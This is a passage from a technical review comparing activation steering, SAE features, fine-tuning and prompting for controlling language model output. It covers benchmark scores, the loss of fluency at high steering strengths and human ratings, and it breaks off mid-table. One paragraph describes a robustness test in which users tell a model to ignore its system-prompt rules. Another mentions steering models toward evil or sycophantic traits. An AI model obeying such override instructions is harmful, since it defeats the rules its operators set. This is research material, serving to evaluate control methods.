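For prompting, GPT-4o mini writes one prompt per concept. Each prompt contains an instruction for Gemma to refer to the concept even where it seems out of context, and some also include worked examples.

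### Three scores and their harmonic mean

GPT-4o mini also judges the answers, giving each one separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept, how closely its topic relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. Wu and colleagues use separate scores because a single overall rating usually did not reflect a missing concept when the answer followed the instruction.

The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

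score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The harmonic mean of scores of 1, 2 and 2 is 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any of the three scores is 0, the final score is 0. An ordinary average would give 1.33 out of 2 to a fluent, relevant answer that lacks the concept, so an unsteered model would look quite successful.

One of the concepts was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", and one of the instructions asked for an explanation of natural selection. With a prompt, Gemma 9B compared natural selection to a sculptor at work and explained how birds' beaks evolve. The judge gave this answer 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other two criteria, for a final score of 1.5. With an SAE feature, the model wrote that natural selection "was a resounding success!" and praised the attendance. That answer received 1, 1 and 2, for a final score of 1.2.

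The final score can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Because no score falls between 0 and 1, a low average means that most answers scored zero. SAEs averaged 0.165, so at least 83 percent of their answers scored zero.

### Prompting first, SAEs far behind

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
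| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

On the smaller model, prompting scored only slightly higher than ReFT-r1 at layer 10 and about the same as LoReFT. On the larger one, it scored well above every other method. Prompting depends on how well the model follows instructions, and the 9B model follows them better. The steering methods gained little or nothing from the larger model.

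The gap between steering and fine-tuning depends partly on how LoReFT is classified. Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning because it trains on examples. But it leaves the weights unchanged and edits the activations of the prompt's tokens at four layers, so it is steering by the definition used here. If LoReFT counts as steering, the best steering method equalled prompting on the 2B model and beat LoRA in every setting.

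The mean-difference vector beat the SAE feature on 58.7 percent of concepts, counting ties as half. That is a narrow margin for a method with a 45 percent higher average, and frequent ties at or near zero may explain it. ReFT-r1 won 81.8 percent of the time and prompting 94.5 percent. (The paper's text gives higher figures for the two steering methods, but these are the averages in its table.)

AxBench also tests whether each method can detect a concept in a text, and the results confirm that a method can detect a concept well but steer poorly. The detection score is the probability that a method gives a random text with the concept a higher score than a random text without it. A linear classifier reached 0.940, almost the best result, yet its direction scored only 0.098 when Wu and colleagues used it to steer. When they chose, for each concept, the SAE feature that detected it best in the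 training examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

### Whether the SAE features were badly chosen

Neuronpedia bases its description of a feature on the texts that activate it, whereas AxBench tests whether amplifying the feature makes the model write about what the description names. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which respond to certain words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce certain words. They argue that few features are both.

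A quick test identifies output features. It multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix that produces the logits to find the 20 words whose logits the direction raises most. It then amplifies the feature while the model processes "In my experience," and measures how much more probable the highest-ranked of those words becomes. This output score is close to 0 if amplifying the feature has no such effect and close to 1 if the effect is very strong.

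One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it had no recognisable effect at moderate strength, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81, and steering with it turned "She saw" into a fluent sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. High output scores were rare in the first half of the network and common in the last third.

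On AxBench, Arad and colleagues dropped every feature with an output score below 0.1. The 9B model's average rose to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, from 0.191 and 0.140 in the original paper. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but the filter accounts for only part of it, because unfiltered features already scored 0.293 and 0.387 in their set-up. At layer 31, the filter added 0.083 and other differences in the set-up added 0.247.

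Filtering also removes concepts from the test, so the filtered average covers only those with a good feature, while the published scores for ReFT-r1 and the others cover all 500. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method, especially since the output score is higher for features that promote a few particular words. Filtering does not help a user who needs one of the discarded concepts.

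Later work on selection has had mixed results. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised AxBench scores on three models, with the smallest relative gain on Gemma 2 9B. *From Input to Output* (2026) had a language model judge each feature from descriptions of both what activates it and what it makes the model write. On the 2B model, the new filter's average score across every possible share of concepts kept was 23.2 percent higher than with no filter and 30.5 percent higher than with filtering by output score. This implies that filtering by output score was slightly worse than not filtering. The unfiltered score was 0.140, so even with the 23 percent gain, SAEs scored far below the 0.731 that prompting reached on the same model and layer.

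### Whether the labels were wrong

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) blame the descriptions as well as the selection. They replaced the machine-written descriptions with tags that people had attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For each feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens that activated it and checked how well a high share predicted each tag. They ignored tags with few posts, removed features with an output score below 0.001 and kept the 50 best matches. The resulting labels were short and concrete, such as "baseball", "dinosaur" and "alcohol".

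They also switched to layers 17 and 32 of the 9B model and to SAEs in which only about ten features are active at a time. They set each feature to a fixed value instead of adding its direction, and chose that value from 20 candidates by cross-validation on 20 instructions. Wu and colleagues had already chosen a separate strength for each concept in AxBench, although the newer paper presents choosing one for each feature as a departure.

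The steering procedure doesn't seem to explain the gain. When Jørgensen and Hansen applied it to 100 random features, using the features' Neuronpedia labels, the scores were close to the original AxBench results. Fixing the feature's value probably isn't the cause either, since it lowered the SAE average from 0.165 to 0.088 in the original paper.

Their ablations suggest that the gains came from the choice of features. Removing the output-score filter lowered results only modestly, and less sparse SAEs did about as well. Features selected by the new method steered better than random ones even when both kept their old Neuronpedia labels. Perhaps a feature that tracks a popular topic across thousands of posts is cleaner. The method did not transfer to Llama 3.1 8B, which Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer well with its public SAEs.

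Their results support a weaker claim than the one in their title, that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". On several forums, the features came close to LoRA's AxBench score of about 0.6 and stayed below prompting. The comparison with LoRA is uncertain because its score comes from the original concepts, and they did not train it on the new ones. Prompting improved clearly with the simpler labels, so LoRA probably would have too.

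The comparison with prompting is fairer because both methods used the same labels and instructions. On the concept score alone, the gap between them almost disappeared. The selected features therefore did make the model write about their topics, and the final score was low mostly because the text became less relevant or less fluent. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to a model, more useful for research than in products. Their work restores support for the claim that SAE features can have the effects their labels describe, but the features are still not a competitive way to control text.

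The judge also made errors. A "cavalry" feature made the model write about a horse, and a "Spain" feature made it write code comments in Spanish, but the judge gave both outputs 0 for the concept, which made their overall scores 0. In a small trial, students gave somewhat higher scores than the judge in some cases, but with no clear bias between methods.

### Training the vector with preferences

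Another reply accepts the benchmark and tries to train better vectors. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). Ordinary training makes texts with the concept more probable. RePS instead compares two answers to the same instruction *x*, one with the concept (yᶜ) and one without it (y). With the vector added, it computes

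Δ = (β/|yᶜ|) · log p(yᶜ | x) − (1/|y|) · log p(y | x)

where |y| is the answer's length in tokens, and training pushes Δ up. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model finds the answer with the concept much less likely than the other. A matching term removes the vector's direction from the activations and trains the model to prefer the answer without the concept.

An earlier preference method, BiPO, also penalised the steered model for departing from the original one. This penalty makes a task like AxBench harder, because the original model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge when answering a programming question. BiPO scored at most 0.22 in every test on the 2B and 9B models.

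The table gives AxBench scores for prompting, for vectors trained in the two ways, and for RePS applied to LoRA and LoReFT. The last two columns are for Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, which were tested on 100 concepts and with longer answers.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
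| Vector, ordinary training | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

The RePS vector outscored prompting only at layer 10 of the smallest model. RePS versions of LoRA and LoReFT outscored prompting at both layers of that model, but no method did so on the larger models. RePS closed about 4 percent of the gap with prompting that ordinary training left on the 12B model, and 13 percent on the 27B model. Wu, Yu and colleagues write that RePS substantially narrows the gap, but this is hardly true of these two largest models.

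Careful tuning raised scores more than the new objective did. In the original AxBench paper, a vector trained in the ordinary way averaged 0.026, the worst result of all. In the RePS paper, a vector with essentially the same objective averaged 0.650 on the same four sets of concepts, and RePS raised this to 0.720. Wu, Yu and colleagues had varied the steering strength during training and searched for settings that steered well. For most steering methods, AxBench had used the settings that worked best for detecting concepts. Some of the original low scores therefore reflect poor tuning, and a bad result for one version of a method is weak evidence of what the method can do.

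RePS has a clearer advantage when someone is trying to defeat the control. Applied in reverse, the vector suppresses a concept, though in ordinary use it did this less well than a prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues then tested 20 rules like those in system prompts by having the user tell the model to ignore its instructions. On the 27B model, the vector scored 0.734 out of 2, compared with 0.275 for a prompt before the user's message and 0.135 for one after it. The attack is itself an instruction, so it works better against prompts when the model follows instructions well, but the user's text can't remove the vector. When the attack consisted of many examples of broken rules, however, a prompt placed after the user's message did about as well as the vector on the 12B model.

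### Copying what a prompt does

In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), Heyman and Vandeputte set out to imitate prompting with steering. They ran the same answer through a model with and without a steering prompt before it, then subtracted the activations without the prompt from those with it. The difference at each token is the vector that the prompt in effect adds there. They found that this vector is large at some positions, such as the ends of sentences and points where the answer could go either way, and close to zero at others, whereas a constant steering vector adds the same amount everywhere.

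Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), lets the amount vary:

h′ = h + α · λ(h) · v, where λ(h) = ReLU(w · h + b)

Here *v* is the steering vector, and *w* and *b* form a small classifier that uses the activation to set how much of *v* to add. If w · h + b is 3 at one token and −2 at another, the method adds 3αv at the first and nothing at the second. Training minimises the squared difference between the steered activations and those the prompt produced. The method can act at one layer or all of them.

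Heyman and Vandeputte tested it on the layer-20 concepts for both Gemma 2 models. All steering results below come from training on the squared difference.

| Method | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Constant vector, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| PSR, one layer | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

PSR at all layers scored higher than prompting on both models. HyperSteer, a 2025 method in which a second network generates the intervention, had already done so narrowly, scoring 0.742 and 1.091. PSR imitates prompting but can outscore it here because GPT-4o mini, a stronger model than Gemma, wrote the answers PSR trains on, and because the benchmark tunes PSR's steering strength for each concept.

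The results only partly support Heyman and Vandeputte's explanation that steering falls short because it treats every token alike. On the 9B model, varying the amount of steering from token to token made no difference when only one layer was steered. Steering all layers instead of one raised the score by 0.150 even with constant vectors, and varying the amount added another 0.067. The number of layers also mattered far more than varying the amount on the 2B model.

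PSR's lead also depends on combining the three judge scores with a harmonic mean. The next table breaks down the scores for PSR at all layers and for Heyman and Vandeputte's own run of prompting. The last column is the arithmetic mean of the three judge scores, calculated from the other columns.

| Model and method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Harmonic score | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
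| 2B, prompting | 0.719 | 1.760 | 1.072 | 0.720 | 1.184 |
| 2B, PSR | 1.064 | 1.427 | 1.042 | 0.871 | 1.178 |
| 9B, prompting | 1.055 | 1.858 | 1.132 | 1.054 | 1.348 |
| 9B, PSR | 1.202 | 1.743 | 1.096 | 1.120 | 1.347 |

PSR included the concept more often than prompting did, but its answers were less relevant and slightly less fluent. The two methods tie on an ordinary average of these scores. The harmonic mean suits this task better because an answer without the concept has failed, though a user who cares more about relevance would still prefer prompting.

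Prompting may also have been at a disadvantage because the evaluation tuned only PSR. It used five instructions to pick the best of 14 PSR strengths for each concept, while prompting relied on a single prompt written by GPT-4o mini. A more equal comparison would have GPT-4o mini write 14 prompts per concept and use the same five instructions to pick the best. The 9B margin of 0.045 seems small enough that this could reverse it.

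The method also did well at giving models a personality trait (evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination). To make the comparison with prompting fairer, Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the steering strength until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. All three models then expressed the traits more strongly with PSR at all layers than with prompting, scoring 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 out of 100 against 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6.

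It was less successful with instructions about format, such as answering in JSON or without commas, which a script can check. On Gemma 2 9B, the best version followed 71.9 percent of them, compared with 85.7 percent for prompting. Some of these instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single vector per instruction type can't convey. Without those, the figures were 78.7 and 85.4 percent. Combining a prompt with PSR at one layer worked better than either method alone, reaching 93.1 percent on the full set with almost no loss of coherence.

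### What inserting a concept can show

AxBench shows that simple steering vectors and SAE features are poor at making small instruction-tuned models mention arbitrary topics, while prompting does this well. The later papers show that well-trained interventions can match prompting on the 2B and 9B models. These results may not hold for the attributes that matter for safety.

In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a model steered with the "alcohol" feature correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user about excessive drinking. The answer scored 1.5 out of 2. The warning would count as a side effect in the film-review task, but AxBench is designed to reward it. Reducing toxicity is the opposite task, because it means keeping something out of every sentence without changing the rest. Making answers honest is even less like the AxBench task, because no set of topics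 or words makes an answer honest. A method could therefore do well on AxBench by adding a few words to the text and still be useless for reducing toxicity or improving honesty.

The judge's relevance score measures only whether an answer is on topic, so an answer full of factual errors can receive full marks. The judge doesn't check whether the steered model has become worse at mathematics or more likely to help with harmful requests. GPT-4o mini wrote the training texts and the prompts, and it also assigned the scores. Methods that learn from its texts may partly be learning what the model counts as an instance of the concept, which would give them an advantage over SAEs.

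The results are also limited by model size. The largest model in any of these tests has 27 billion parameters, and prompting still did much better than RePS on it. PSR's wins on AxBench were on models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Prompting improves as models get better at following instructions, so it might well regain its lead on current frontier models.

### No decoding-time methods

AxBench and the papers on output scores, Stack Exchange labels, RePS and PSR did not test any decoding-time methods, such as FUDGE, GeDi or DExperts. The largest body of evidence on steering therefore compares it with prompting and fine-tuning, but not with the methods researchers had developed specifically to control text.

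AxBench could easily add the earlier methods it omits. Its 144 examples per concept could train a FUDGE classifier, and fine-tuning two copies of the 2B model, one on each half of the examples, would supply the expert and anti-expert that DExperts needs to control the 9B model. An and colleagues' table of word scores would take even less computation, and AxBench's own results suggest it might do well. In the detection test, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, close to the best score of 0.942. The examples may make detection too easy, since word counts can also pick up patterns typical of the model that generated them. But if vocabulary alone identifies most of these concepts, changing the probabilities of the right words might be enough to insert many of them.

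## What happens to fluency as steering gets stronger

Studies that report results across a range of steering strengths mostly find that control improves at first with little loss of fluency, then levels off, and that the text breaks down soon afterwards. AxBench tries 14 strengths for each steering method but reports only the score at the best one, so it doesn't show what happens to the text at the others.

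### Summaries at eleven strengths

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on summarization tasks. Summaries suit this test because a reader can check them against the source, whereas a made-up film review has no facts to check. The models summarized short messenger conversations in one sentence, news articles in three and scientific papers in ten.

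The four attributes were topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity. For each, Braun and colleagues computed a mean-difference vector, usually from 100 pairs of texts, and added it at strengths from −5 to 5. A negative strength pushes the text away from the attribute. They generally tested each setting on 250 documents.

The table shows the results of steering for readability. GPT-5 mini rated simplicity, faithfulness to the source and fluency from 0 to 1. The last column is the number of different word pairs divided by the total, so lower values mean more repetition.

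| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness | Fluency | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| −1.5 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
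| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Nearly all the useful control comes at strengths between −1 and 1, where fluency never falls below 0.93. Going from −1 to −2 makes the text only slightly more complex but cuts its fluency by more than half. Raising the strength above 0.5 does not make the text any simpler. Braun and colleagues write that quality degrades substantially above a strength of 2, but that threshold seems too high, since their own judge's fluency score had already fallen by more than a quarter at 1.5.

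Two later studies found a similar pattern. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven types of question. Control rose with strength for every type, but fluency fell at high strengths. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), control levelled off as strength increased, while perplexity and repetition worsened sharply.

### Invented facts come before repetition

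Braun and colleagues describe two stages of breakdown. At first the model invents facts that suit the target attribute, and at higher strengths it repeats words associated with that attribute. Summarising a news article about Finnair's flights over Ukraine, a small Llama model wrote without steering that people had criticised the airline on social media. With positive steering at a strength of 1.5, the same model wrote that Finnair had won praise for reassuring its passengers. The steered summary is positive and mostly fluent, so neither a sentiment classifier nor a perplexity score would reveal that the praise was invented.

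To measure the first stage, Braun and colleagues counted contradictions of the source by hand in 25 summaries per setting. For the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, they found 4 without steering, 10 with negative sentiment steering at −1.5 and 9 with positive steering at 1.5. The two readability settings gave 7 and 5. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the count rose from 1 without steering to 3 and 4 with the two sentiment settings. They conclude that steering content causes more invention than steering style. This is plausible, because a positive summary of bad news has to add good news that the source doesn't contain, but the samples are too small to establish it.

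Steering too strongly can also weaken control. Topic scores rose as strength increased to 2 but fell at 5, because the text was too degraded to discuss the topic properly.

Toxicity behaved differently from the other attributes. Steering alone produced almost no toxic text until the strength reached about 2, and by then the summaries were often just repeated swear words. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training. Their experiment could not test whether steering removes toxicity, since the unsteered summaries contained almost none.

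### Steering, prompting and both together

Braun and colleagues conclude that steering gives stronger control than prompting on small models and about equal control on large ones. The small-model result depends heavily on the steering strength. On news articles, the smallest Llama model's output had an average sentiment of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. A prompt asking for optimism raised it to 0.27, steering at strength 1 raised it to 0.20, and steering at strength 2 raised it to 0.79. Steering therefore raised sentiment more than prompting did only at strength 2, which damages the text, while prompting had a negligible effect on quality.

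Combining prompting with steering looks more useful. With Gemma 12B, a prompt plus steering at 0.5 in either direction moved average sentiment to about 0.5 or −0.5. Steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to do the same. If sentiment steering damages text at roughly the same strengths as readability steering, adding the prompt gives this much control with almost no loss of fluency. The advantage disappears above a strength of 1, where the combination damaged summaries more than steering alone did.

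### Forcing a tense

Grammar is a narrower steering target than sentiment. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B towards a tense (such as the past) or an aspect (such as the progressive, "is driving"). They tried every layer and a wide range of strengths, and reported the best combination of layer and strength for each task.

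An output counted as degenerate if it had no verb or repeated too many words or word sequences. Efficacy was the share of outputs that had the right tense or aspect and were not degenerate. When the models could write any sentence, efficacy for tense was 94 percent for Llama and 96 percent for Qwen, so at most 6 and 4 percent of the outputs were degenerate. For aspect, efficacy was 66 and 51 percent. Efficacy was lower when the models had to repeat a given sentence or convert it to another form, ranging from 18 to 73 percent. Low efficacy doesn't show how many outputs were degenerate, because outputs with the wrong tense or aspect also lower it.

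In 19 of the 28 set-ups, perplexity rose only a little, which Klerings and colleagues define as a relative change below 10. In one of the other nine, steering Qwen's aspect in free sentences, text quality collapsed even though this setting had the highest efficacy. The check for verbs and repetition evidently misses some broken text.

Some steered outputs were fluent but still failures. When asked for a sentence, Llama described a sunset over the ocean before steering. With the present-tense vector, it introduced itself as a 25-year-old woman who had been a vegetarian for ten years. It also introduced itself as a 25-year-old in response to two other prompts. Each sentence is grammatical and in the right tense, so the repetition is noticeable only across several outputs.

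The useful strengths were 5 to 25 for Llama and 100 to 250 for Qwen. Qwen's activations are larger, so changing them by the same proportion takes a longer vector. Knowing a safe strength for one model is therefore little help in choosing one for another.

### How perplexity can miss a breakdown

Perplexity can improve when a text becomes repetitive, because a language model soon assigns a high probability to the next repeat. Suppose a steered model writes ten ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 50, and then 90 tokens of a loop, each with a probability of 0.9. The perplexity of the whole text is about 1.6. A text made entirely of the ordinary tokens would have a perplexity of 50, so the broken text scores about 30 times better.

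The effect on perplexity depends on how the text breaks down. Random or unusual words raise perplexity, while a repeating loop lowers it once the model can predict the repetition. These effects can offset each other in an average over many texts, making it look normal, so any study of strong steering should also report a measure of repetition. In the summarisation study, the share of distinct word pairs changed more than the other quality measures at moderate strengths. This measure is also imperfect, since simple language naturally reuses words.

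### Activations outside their usual range

The most common explanation for the breakdown is that strong steering produces activations unlike any that the later layers received in training. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often has to be about as long as the activation, or longer. Adding a vector of equal length at right angles to the activation makes the activation 41 percent longer and turns it by 45 degrees. If the vector is twice as long, the activation more than doubles in length and turns by 63 degrees.

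*Why Steering Works* (2026) builds a theory on this idea. It assumes that ordinary activations lie close to a limited region of activation space and that the model's output becomes less reliable as steering moves them away from it. The theory therefore can't serve as evidence for either assumption.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* provides a test of the explanation that strong steering reduces fluency by pushing activations out of their usual range. It trains a diffusion model to remove noise from a language model's ordinary activations. After each steering step, it adds some noise to the steered activation and uses the diffusion model to remove it, which moves the activation back towards its usual range. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this gave a better trade-off between concept and fluency than feature steering alone. The result supports the explanation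 because merely undoing the steering would have lowered the concept score too.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) provides weaker support. It describes a transformer whose layers keep only the strongest components of a sparse code and can therefore discard unusual ones. This model lost fluency more slowly than a standard transformer as steering strength increased. But the two models differ in other ways, and steering introduced the concepts poorly in both, with peak scores of about 0.23 and 0.18.

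A simpler remedy restores the activation's original length after steering:

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖

*A Coin Flip Per Token* found that combining this rescaling with a penalty on repeated words consistently helped, but its test doesn't separate their effects. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) applied both corrections in every steered run, and steering every token still raised the perplexity of Gemma 2 2B from 23.0 to 41.2. The change in length therefore can't be the whole problem. Either the change in direction causes much of the damage, or the damage builds up over many tokens.

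### Steering some tokens and not others

Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, including those where the text already has the attribute. Several methods try to avoid these unnecessary pushes. (PSR, which learns from a prompt how much to steer each token, is a related idea.)

Braun and colleagues tested the simplest version. At each token, their method measures how far the activation lies along the line from the average negative example to the average positive one, and adds nothing if the activation is already past the positive average. This reduced the damage to the text but also weakened control. For readability, the loss of control was larger than the gain in quality on all three datasets, so lowering the steering strength might have worked as well.

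Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), from Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replaces the yes-or-no decision with a sliding scale. To reduce toxicity, it works as follows:

1. Run 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences through the model and average each sentence's activations at every layer.
2. Reduce these averages to five dimensions, so that the classifier in the next step can't rely on accidental differences between so few sentences.
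3. Train a classifier at each layer to estimate the probability *g* that an activation comes from toxic text.
4. During generation, add gαv instead of αv at each token.

A token with a *g* of 0.9 gets almost the full push, and one with 0.05 gets hardly any. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues varied the steering strength from 0 to 10 and found that, at any given level of toxicity, DSAS had lower perplexity than the same steering method without it. They also compared the methods while allowing perplexity to rise by at most 5 percent and the score on a general knowledge test to fall by at most 3 percent. Within those limits, adding DSAS to mean-difference steering reduced toxicity from 13.7 to 8.6 percent on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from 4.5 to 3.5 percent on Gemma 2 2B, and from 14.2 to 9.8 percent on Qwen 2.5 7B.

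However, the perplexity in this study measures how well the steered model predicts Wikipedia sentences, not how fluently it writes. Wikipedia is rarely toxic, so DSAS hardly steers there, and the score would stay low even if the method made every text it did steer incoherent.

In one example, the DSAS paper steers a model away from bananas, which stand in for toxic content. Given the opening of a fairy tale, the model began to discuss computer code under ordinary steering but told a normal story with DSAS. But when the prompt was about a monkey that loves bananas, the model with DSAS wrote that the monkey lives in a text file. DSAS protects the fluency of text that needs no steering, but it may do much less for text that needs steering.

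### Choosing half the tokens

Eshraghi and colleagues fixed the share of tokens steered and varied only which tokens those were. Their first method, CFP, steers a token when its activation's alignment with the wanted behaviour falls below a threshold. They set the threshold to steer the desired share of tokens, such as half.

The second method, CLABS, also takes recent tokens into account. At each token it computes an error *e*, the gap between a target alignment and the current one, and a running average *m* of recent errors. It then steers with probability

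p = p₀ + e + 0.2m, where m = 0.8 · (previous m) + 0.2e

Values outside 0 to 1 are cut off, and p₀ sets the overall share. Suppose p₀ is 0 and a token falls short by 0.5 after a stretch of on-target text. Then *m* is 0.1 and the probability of steering is 52 percent. If the shortfall continues for many tokens, *m* approaches 0.5 and the probability rises to 60 percent, so memory makes only a modest difference with these settings.

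The table shows the effect on Gemma 2 2B when it answered ordinary instructions. Repetition is the rate of repeated three-word sequences.

| Tokens steered | Perplexity, less toxicity | Repetition, less toxicity | Perplexity, more fear | Repetition, more fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 0.01 | 23.0 | 0.01 |
| None, prompt only | 23.5 | 0.01 | 24.1 | 0.01 |
| All | 41.2 | 0.09 | 48.6 | 0.12 |
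| Random half | 30.2 | 0.04 | 33.1 | 0.05 |
| Half, chosen by CFP | 24.5 | 0.02 | 27.1 | 0.03 |
| Half, chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 0.01 | 25.4 | 0.02 |

For fear, CLABS avoided about 90 percent of the perplexity increase that came from steering every token. In a separate test on emotional text, it kept 89 to 92 percent of the full effect while steering about half the tokens. Eshraghi and colleagues kept the strength fixed, so their results don't show how much fluency CLABS recovers compared with steering every token at the same level of control. Steering every token slightly less strongly might have done nearly as well, because in the summarisation study a small reduction in strength often restored most of the fluency with little loss of control.

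One experiment avoids this problem because CLABS did better than random token selection on both toxicity and perplexity. With half the tokens steered, choosing them at random reduced Gemma's toxicity score by 0.12 with a perplexity of 9.8. CLABS reduced it by 0.24 with a perplexity of 8.6, close to the unsteered model's 8.4. Without its memory, CLABS reduced toxicity by 0.21 with a perplexity of 8.9. The choice of tokens therefore matters, and most of the benefit comes from basing that choice on the current token.

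Prompting caused almost no loss of fluency in these tests, but it changed behaviour less than either method did when that method could steer more than a small share of tokens. Both models in the study were base models, so prompting would probably work better on current chat models.

### Errors that feed on themselves

A language model chooses each word based partly on its own earlier output, so one strange word can make the next more likely to be strange. Steering could start this loop, which could then continue without further steering. The repeated words in heavily steered text fit this explanation, but these studies don't test it separately.

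The closest evidence comes from a small experiment by Klerings and colleagues on which tokens to steer. Llama was asked to repeat "It is snowing." When they added the past-tense vector only at the token before the verb, it produced "It was snowing." When they kept adding the vector as the sentence went on, it produced "It was a day". The output was worse with continued steering, but the model was also conditioning on its own altered words, so either could be the cause. A better test would remove the vector once a loop had begun, remove its effects from the stored keys and values, and check whether the loop continued.

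### The same trade-off in older methods

Other control methods also lose fluency at high strength. Classifier-guided decoding did so in the July 2026 comparison, and controlling text with DExperts also raised perplexity.

*Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) compares DExperts with its own model, STAR-LDM, across a range of steering strengths. STAR-LDM adds a planning stage to GPT-2 Large. Before it writes, it refines random noise over 50 steps into a vector that represents the meaning of the coming text. A small classifier can push this vector towards an attribute at each step.

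The STAR-LDM evaluation used 1,000 neutral prompts each for sentiment and toxicity, with ten continuations per prompt, and measured perplexity with Llama 3.2 3B. STAR-LDM had a better trade-off between control and fluency than DExperts, both for making text negative and for reducing toxicity. Its strongly negative texts had lower perplexity than GPT-2 Large's ordinary output. Low perplexity can indicate repetitive text, but the variety of three-word sequences held up, so repetition probably doesn't explain the result.

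STAR-LDM's advantage may come from the same mechanism as the diffusion clean-up for steered activations. In both, a model trained on normal examples pulls the vector back towards its usual range after something else has pushed it away. DExperts only filters out unlikely words, which is a cruder correction.

None of these studies ran DExperts and a steering vector at a range of strengths on the same model, so they can't show which loses fluency sooner. Braun and colleagues list a comparison of steering with decoding methods and fine-tuning as future work.

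## What human readers found

Nearly all the scores in the comparisons so far came from software. People can object to things a classifier doesn't measure, such as an absurdly warm reply.

### Prompting and decoding methods on one model

The main human test of the older methods on instruction-tuned models is ConGenBench, which Ashok and Póczos introduced in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (2024). They compared prompting with FUDGE, DExperts and two other decoding-time methods, but not with activation steering.

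Each method wrote one continuation for each of 50 prompts, or 20 for topic control. Three workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk rated every text from 1 to 10 for the target attribute and for fluency. Ashok and Póczos mixed in a few easy texts and rejected work from anyone who misjudged them. The first author also wrote continuations as a human baseline.

The table gives average attribute scores on Mistral 7B Instruct. Re-ranking generates several candidates and keeps the one that a classifier scores highest. NeuroLogic drafts a continuation after each candidate word and favours the words whose drafts score well.

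| Method | Non-toxic | Positive | World news | Sensational | Exciting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (first author) | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 | 7.24 | 7.44 |
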